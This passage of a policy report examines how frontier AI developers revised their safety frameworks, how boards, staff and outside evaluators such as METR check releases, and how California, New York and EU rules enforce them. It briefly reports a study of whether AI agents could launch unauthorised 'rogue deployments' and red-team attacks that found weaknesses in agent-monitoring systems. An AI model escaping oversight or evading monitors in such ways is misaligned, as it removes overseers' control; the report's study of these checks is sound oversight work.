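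The Roadmap may eventually cover some of what the pause commitment did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic planned a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. This would be a policy proposal rather than a promise to stop.

### A broken promise, or a more candid one

People who think Anthropic broke a promise can point to its public statement that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had protections that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to be binding, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them. If the company gained trust from that impression, it kept the benefit after giving up the obligation.

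Defenders of the revision reply that the commitment had always been conditional. Every version since 2023 had included a clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards in response to other developers, and Anthropic had always kept the power to amend the policy. GovAI had doubted that the company would ever pause. In its view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the commitment and used the clause to escape it, or dropped the commitment openly. GovAI's first reaction to the revision was rather negative, but it came to prefer the third option because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

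The defenders are right about the text, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to conclude that a rival's conduct met the clause's conditions, and to press the government to regulate. Instead it used its unconditional power to amend, while conceding that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the commitment in anticipation of a problem that the clause would have required it to show existed.

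Still, Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that a developer can revise its framework openly.

Criticism continued into November, as Anthropic prepared to go public. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported on a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the February decision on pausing, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done. The statement is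 good evidence that the company had lost trust, but it doesn't settle what the old commitment meant.

Twelve days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A developer that no longer promises to pause can evidently still do so, and investors may not mind. But when a pause is at the company's discretion, outsiders can't predict when it will happen or point to a breach if it never does.

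### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months. In April it clarified the AI research threshold, because readers had noticed that the February wording could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double. The choice mattered because, in informal estimates from November, employees put their own productivity gain far above a factor of two, while the estimates for overall progress were close to two.

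Anthropic said on its web page that the April changes did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. The changelog gave the same overall assessment but also reported "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold. Someone who read only the summary could have missed them.

A second amendment in April tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and this change went in both directions:

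| | February 2026 | May 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as teams with experts | Substitute for scarce, world-leading experts | Harder to cross |
| Size of the catastrophe | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |

A 90-day delay for looser rules would be hard to apply here because the two parts belong to one definition. The developer could solve this by keeping both thresholds in force during the notice period and treating a model as over the limit if it crossed either one.

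In July, Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again, specifying that a steady pace of progress would not cross it, however much AI contributed. It also narrowed the group of staff entitled to see completely unredacted Risk Reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. But it added a requirement to disclose, in general terms, when it had redacted something from the public version.

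The new wording took effect on 8 July. The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, when the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic disclosed the change in that report. But the estimate was so close to the threshold that clarifying what counts as doubling could have decided whether the threshold was met.

The July wording counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, and in November the company declared the threshold met based on what it expected. This suggests that Anthropic did not simply make the threshold harder to cross, since a developer that wanted only to avoid crossing it would be unlikely to let an expected doubling count.

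### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of danger. OpenAI dropped it in the April 2025 revision. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI also dropped a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new kinds of risk, although it had acknowledged in the first framework that its list of dangers was almost certainly incomplete. In the same revision, OpenAI added criteria for choosing which dangers to track, reports on whether its safeguards were sufficient, and its competitor clause.

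OpenAI began another revision in 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical level in cybersecurity. The 2025 text called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards for that level, but OpenAI had paused only part of the work on Astra. OpenAI was therefore writing the rule for Critical models already knowing which model it would apply to and what the company would lose in a full halt.

Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 made several passages less specific:

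| Subject | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Safety cases | The company "will" update them | The company "may" update them if it considers this necessary |
| Monitoring after release | Four named kinds of evidence | "Post-market monitoring" |
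| Oversight | Three named internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision for weighing risk against theirs | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

Google DeepMind also added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September and introduced tracked capability levels in April 2026. It was therefore watching for more kinds of danger while committing less firmly to how it would respond. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The company may have learned that some of the old details were unhelpful. For instance, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace is difficult to measure, as Anthropic's experience shows.

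### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, as they stood in October 2025, on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, and reduces risks, and how it oversees the whole process. The four areas count equally. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a commitment such as "we will".

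In the latest version of the study, Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score just over 50 percent. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting what others have written, but even the best existing provisions fall well short of the standard. None of the companies states a numerical limit on the risk it is willing to impose on society.

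The scores measure companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company will score badly if it protects its models well but writes vaguely, and well if it promises much but delivers little. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the February rewrite.

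Two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, revised their frameworks during the study, which let the researchers see how the new wording affected their scores. In February 2025, xAI said that outside experts would test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also said that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but later said only that it "may" do so.

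xAI's February draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's levels on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI broke no commitment, because the thresholds were only in a draft, but anyone who had used them to predict what xAI would do with such a model would have been wrong.

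### Telling learning from retreat

How much these revisions matter depends on what a framework is for. Frequent changes are healthy if it mainly helps a company experiment with ways of managing risk, but each change makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to experimentation than to accountability.

A developer can revise a commitment without undermining it if outsiders can tell learning from retreat. Three things help them judge a change that loosens a rule. The first is whether the developer made the change before knowing the result it would affect. The second is whether the reason for the change could also have led to a stricter rule. A better understanding of how attacks happen could justify a stricter or a looser rule, whereas "the safeguard is too expensive" is only ever a reason to reduce the safeguard.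 The third is whether the developer added a new constraint to replace the old one.

| Change | Before the result was known? | Could the reason also support a stricter rule? | Replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles the interval between tests, 2024 | No, it had just missed a deadline | Hardly | Partly: better tracking of weak elicitation |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, 2025 | Probably not | Yes | No |
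| Anthropic drops the pause commitment, 2026 | Yes, though it could see a costly crossing coming | Partly: it promises more if rivals are careful | Yes, but mainly reports and goals |
| Google DeepMind drops the doubling figure, 2025 | Unclear | No clear reason given | No |

A change can be right even if it does badly on this test, because developers sometimes discover that a threshold is badly chosen only when a model reaches it. A change can also do well for the wrong reasons. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer in 2024 because nobody could predict confidently how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty could equally have supported a larger buffer, so it doesn't explain why the company loosened the requirement. A replacement may also not restrain the same decision. For example, a developer can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and still release the model.

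The direction of many changes is more informative than the motive for one. If developers only corrected mistakes, and their first rules were too lax as often as too strict, about half of the corrections would tighten a rule. Zhu found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. With 40 independent changes, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 900 times. The comparison is weaker evidence against developers if they made the first thresholds deliberately cautious, because they would then mostly loosen them as they learned more. Anthropic says this about its early threshold for autonomous replication, which it set partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the danger. That explanation is harder to apply to a promise to test safeguards with outside experts.

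Whenever developers loosen a rule, they could make these judgements much easier by publishing the latest relevant test results they had at the time. They could also apply both the old and the new wording to the next model and report both outcomes, which would show whether its release depended on the change.

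## Checks by boards, staff and outside reviewers

The public sees only what a developer publishes about its decision to release a model or to change a rule that would have blocked the release, but directors, employees and invited reviewers can see much more. Their power to restrain the developer depends largely on when they see this information and whether anyone has to act on their objections.

### From test result to release

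Anthropic staff with expertise in each danger assess the risks and draft a Risk Report covering all the company's public models and some internal ones. Colleagues comment on the draft, and Anthropic usually also consults outsiders it trusts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal comments only after this. Many models come out between Risk Reports, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves those releases based on the company's other risk assessments.

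| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the assessment | Staff experts | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Reviews it | Other staff, usually with some outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | An internal body that the framework doesn't name |
| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | The same unnamed body |
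| Can step in | The board and the Trust, which must both approve if marginal risk plays a major part | The board, which can reverse the decision | Not specified |

Anthropic's directors can presumably overrule their chief executive too, as most boards can, but they don't normally have to review a release beforehand. By the time they object, customers may already be using the model, and withdrawing it is much harder than refusing permission. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level, and considers this a fairly easy way to increase accountability.

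Anthropic already requires that approval, and the Trust's, for decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk. A company under competitive pressure will be especially tempted by such arguments, so the stricter requirement makes sense. But the officers who would need the extra votes also approve the report's reasoning, so they can avoid the votes by concluding that the absolute risk is low.

Anthropic has also loosened its internal review. Its February 2026 policy required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in the report. By July the company promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which can come from the people who drafted the report.

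Adding reviewers helps less if they all depend on the same document. Suppose four readers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a serious error in a report. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. But if the error is that the drafters left out a worrying test run, none of the four can notice it from the report alone.

### What employees can report

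The employees who ran the tests would know about the missing run. They may also know that a colleague tested a weaker version of the model, or that a manager wanted a reassuring answer by Friday.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, they can take it to a member of the board. This matters because the same officer interprets the policy, approves releases and receives complaints. Anthropic promises to investigate every report, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board each quarter, even about complaints it could not substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.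 This should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone.

Anthropic's employees can also check what the company tells the public. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out something a reader would need. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Because this promise covers criticism and not confidential information, an employee could probably say that a risk assessment was poor but might not be allowed to publish the results that prove it.

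The reporting channel has two other limits. It handles only breaches of the policy, so an employee can't use it to report a release they think is dangerous but permitted. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it has to tell the board but only "may" tell the public, so outsiders can't know whether there were no complaints in a given year or many.

With the first section's figures for a clear result and no close rival, the release rule holds only if p, the chance that others recognise a breach, is above 24 percent. A complaint that stays inside the company doesn't raise p, although the board may still act on it. The possibility that an employee will go public does raise p, so protection from retaliation matters. Unless the law provides its own remedy, a company's promise of protection is weakest when the company most wants employees to stay silent.

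### Goals and reports in place of hard commitments

Anthropic reports its own progress on the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to GovAI, the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, so the only penalty is damage to its reputation.

| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | Met by April 2026, then replaced with more detailed goals for the projects |
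| Write an internal report on how new data-retention policies could improve safeguards | Met by April 2026 |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in the bug bounty do | Met in October 2026, by Anthropic's own comparison |

A company can meet the first goal by starting the projects and the second by finishing a document, even if neither makes its models any safer. The third is more demanding because it requires a level of performance. A developer that wants to report success has a reason to choose easier goals, so readers can't learn much from the share it meets unless they also see the goals. Replacing the launch goal with more detailed ones was therefore a good change.

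Anthropic must list missed goals and changes to the Roadmap in its Risk Reports. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier description of them. If it started using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

These duties have brought out some unflattering facts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, points out that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but changed his mind because this one contained a lot of alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that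 the company isn't leaving out the most alarming information.

The filter gap is good evidence that Anthropic will publish an embarrassing failure once it finds one. But the company took most of a year to notice this weakness in one of the few protections it promises unconditionally. A report can only be as accurate as the company's knowledge of its own systems, and reviewers who rely on the report will repeat any mistakes in it.

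The reports may also describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the whole allowance in August, when it published a report on its models as of 15 July. If the company concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis. It may reach that conclusion some time after staff start using the model.

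### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic commits to an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the company's conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic did not declare the threshold met until November 2026, so this commitment can't have triggered the reviews that METR published before then. It is unclear when the commitment will take effect, because the declaration rested on future models that the company did not name.

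Anthropic selects the reviewers, and since April the Trust has had to approve them. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. The people who carry out the review, and their superiors, may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Reviewers receive almost the whole report. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers then comment publicly on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

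METR had several kinds of access in 2026. For its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the other material from that review, which METR used again when it examined the February Risk Report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

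| METR's work | What it could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR commented on the redactions |
| Pilot study of four companies | The companies' most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI | Companies could redact non-public information or withdraw, but could not veto the report |
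| Study of AI research at Anthropic, published in November | A private version of the August Risk Report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

In the pilot study, a company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices. METR stood by its findings but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed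 the evaluation.

The terms were better by November. METR could state whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers then knew that most of the key evidence was missing. They still had to trust METR's interpretation of it, but that is a better position than trusting the company alone.

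An outside review can also lead a company to correct its document. When METR criticised the evidence in the February Risk Report, Anthropic prepared changes. METR then published one review of the original report and another that accounted for the changes. It recommended that people read the first, which preserved a record of Anthropic's original argument.

### Reviews that come after the release

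Anthropic's timetable makes it hard for an outside review to affect the decision it examines. After the chief executive approves a report, the company submits it to the board and the Trust, and sends it to reviewers within a week of that submission. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

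In practice the wait has varied. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report appeared 30 days after the report, but METR took 67 days to publish one review of the August Risk Report and 83 to publish another. By 5 November, when the last review appeared, the July models were nearly four months old and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1. Much of the longer delay probably reflects how deeply METR looked, since its wider study took 11 weeks, and a quicker review might have missed more.

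A late review can still help people judge the next release, and a company that expects one may write more carefully. But it can't undo harm from a model that people are already misusing. METR also tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These tests can persuade a developer to wait, but the developer can still release the model.

Giving a reviewer the power to block a release would prevent the developer from weighing a bad review against the revenue from launching, but there are real objections. If each Anthropic model took 83 days to review and the company had a new one ready every 69 days (the gap between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2), reviewers would fall two weeks further behind with each model. A reviewer might also become too cautious, because people would blame it for approving a dangerous model but would rarely notice the benefits lost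 by delaying a safe one. The developer would also have a much stronger reason to choose a lenient reviewer, so someone else would have to choose the reviewer.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Their job is to check that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

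Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. They could therefore discover a test run that was left out of the report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them.

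In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun similar work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment, desks and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in those categories, so it would settle any dispute over redacting a finding that reflected badly on it.

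Two earlier exercises suggest that evaluators can find new weaknesses by testing a company's systems directly. In March a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. A reviewer with only a written description of the monitoring would probably have missed these weaknesses.

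Evaluators need the right expertise and methods as well as access. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. An evaluator who tests a model without the software that turns it into an agent may underestimate what it can do.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Anthropic's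 rules for reviewers exclude current relationships of that kind, but not friendships or hopes of a future job.

METR's conduct so far is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it disagreed with the company about whether the July models could have crossed the AI research threshold. But both times it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither disagreement would have required Anthropic to withdraw a model. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator thinks a release is too dangerous and the company disagrees.

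Gyges makes a stronger point about authority. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, while METR's come from an agreement with the company it examines. METR has never claimed otherwise. Before it had this kind of access, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Wider access also creates a security risk, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit it. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with an employee's access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

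Anthropic could give its evaluators some power over releases without giving them a full veto. For example, a written objection from them could hold a release for 14 days while the board and the Trust considered it. If releasing 90 days early is worth $200 million, as in the earlier example, a 14-day hold would cost about $31 million. A company could bear that even if the objection was wrong, and the directors would have to decide before customers had the model. But the company would be granting this power voluntarily, and its board could take it away by amending the policy.

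## Enforcement by law and by governments

A company's board can't revoke a power granted by law. How far a law restrains a release depends largely on who sets the threshold. A law on restaurants, for example, could require each one to publish and follow its own kitchen rules. It could set a rule itself, such as a maximum fridge temperature. Or it could forbid a restaurant to open until an inspector approves the kitchen.

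| Legal design | Who sets the threshold | What the authority can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | Penalise the developer for departing from its own text | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Meet a level set by someone else | Lawmakers or a regulator | Penalise a developer that falls short, whatever its own text requires | The EU's AI Act, in part |
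| Get permission first | The developer proposes, the regulator agrees | Refuse permission, or stop sales that go beyond it | US rules for many medical devices |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, covers California, New York and Illinois, the three US states that have enacted laws on the most capable models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

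### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

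The framework has to describe how the developer defines its thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the law sets no thresholds itself, and it does not require a developer to delay release or internal use when a model crosses one of the developer's own. A developer could comply with the law by adopting a framework that lets its chief executive decide after considering the test results.

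The definition of catastrophic risk does contain a baseline. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", a term that covers today's general-purpose AI models. A developer can therefore discount information its model provides if a textbook or website provides the same, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. This prevents each new AI model from raising the baseline for the next. However, the exclusion covers only information, and a model that guides someone through a failed experiment may provide more than that.

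Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. They have 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. A developer that loosened a threshold on 1 March and released a model the next day could apparently meet the deadline by publishing the change on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old text binds the company until then, but the statute doesn't settle the point. Anthropic has made a stricter promise to publish changes by the day they take effect.

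A developer breaches the law if it fails to comply with its framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. False or misleading statements are exempt if made reasonably and in good faith, but the exemption doesn't cover failures to comply with the framework, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own rule can still be liable.

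Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, shows that one draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but both requirements were later removed. An analysis for the California Legislature lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

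Even the higher figure would have been small beside the sums at stake in a release. In the first section's worked example, the rule failed when the result was ambiguous and when a rival was about to release. The extra penalty X needed to make it hold is

X = (G − p × L − R) ÷ p,

where G is the gain from releasing now, p the chance that others recognise a breach, L the loss this would bring, and R the value the developer puts on the harm it avoids.

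| Situation | G | p × L + R | p | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous result | 200 | 130 | 0.1 | 700 |
| Rival about to release | 300 | 230 | 0.3 | 233 |

*Amounts in millions of dollars; the figures are invented.*

California's maximum penalty would be far too low in both cases unless a court counted hundreds of violations. In the example's third failing case, the developer amends the rule first, so there is no breach and no penalty.

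SB 53 probably does more by raising p. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks may report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the ambiguous case, raising p from 10 to 25 percent would make the rule hold without any fine. However, legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it presumably doesn't cover outside evaluators who work inside a company but are employed elsewhere.

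The legally enforceable document may also differ from the one the public knows. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, the Attorney General would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements or another law.

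### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against deception or sabotage of safety research by the model, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

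OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

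The Midas Project's last point is the stronger one, because a developer that explains an unclear rule on the day it applies the rule already knows which interpretation it needs. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the text ambiguous. But if a court did, OpenAI would have a reasonable defence, which it wouldn't have had under a precise rule.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation hurt OpenAI's reputation somewhat, but other developers got no official ruling on how to read such a clause.

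### New York's RAISE Act

New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with SB 53.

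New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that test regardless of what the developer's own framework allowed. The final version relies on California's approach, in which developers publish a framework and follow it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's text replaced much of the original, but several of New York's provisions survived. For example, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

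Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts. Five proven violations could cost a company $13 million in New York and $5 million in California, both small amounts for a company with revenue above $500 million.

New York's more important addition may be a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that this office can make rules. It might require more exact frameworks, for instance by making developers name the test behind each threshold. The level of detail in frameworks is also an open question in California, and Singer and colleagues list it among the early choices that will shape how the state's law works.

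### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to comply. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the few providers whose models the Act treats as posing such risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere.

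A company that signs the Code has to write a release rule with most of the parts described earlier. It must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model hasn't reached. It must also describe the safeguards it expects each tier to need and explain in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not go ahead. OpenAI's 2025 framework would fit these requirements poorly because it named a Critical level but had no safeguard standard for it.

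The company must also include a safety margin, which makes the rule stricter, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority test, which lets a new system be slightly worse. The margin must reflect possible weaknesses in the tests, later gains in capability, and the chance that safeguards fail. For example, if the ceiling on a test is 60 percent, the company's tests usually miss 5 points of ability, and new tools typically add 8 points after release, a model should score below 47 percent. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a company can argue for a smaller one.

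Developers therefore still choose their own tiers, as in California, but the underlying duty comes from the AI Act. A California developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied with that part of SB 53, whereas the European Commission can conclude that a developer's framework is itself inadequate.

#### Similarly safe or safer

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which makes it a baseline test with legal consequences. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must then meet three conditions:

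- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- nothing known about its design, abilities or safeguards suggests a greater risk.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that a model that qualifies does not need the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The model's developer may also be exempt from publishing a summary of its safety documents, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

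The Code's allowance for negligible differences is necessary because benchmark scores vary by chance. A new model that is exactly as capable as its reference has about a 50 percent probability of scoring higher on any one benchmark. The probability that it scores no higher on any of ten independent benchmarks is only about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). But the Code doesn't fix the size of the allowance, and a generous one could let real increases in capability through.

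Requiring a full assessment of the reference model limits how far the baseline can drift. If model B qualifies by comparison with model A and skips part of the process, B presumably can't serve as the reference for model C. A company must also know the reference model well, which makes it difficult to use a rival's model because the company can rarely inspect its safeguards. The provision should mostly help companies release smaller or cheaper versions of their own models, since a new flagship usually scores higher than the last one.

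#### What the Commission can do

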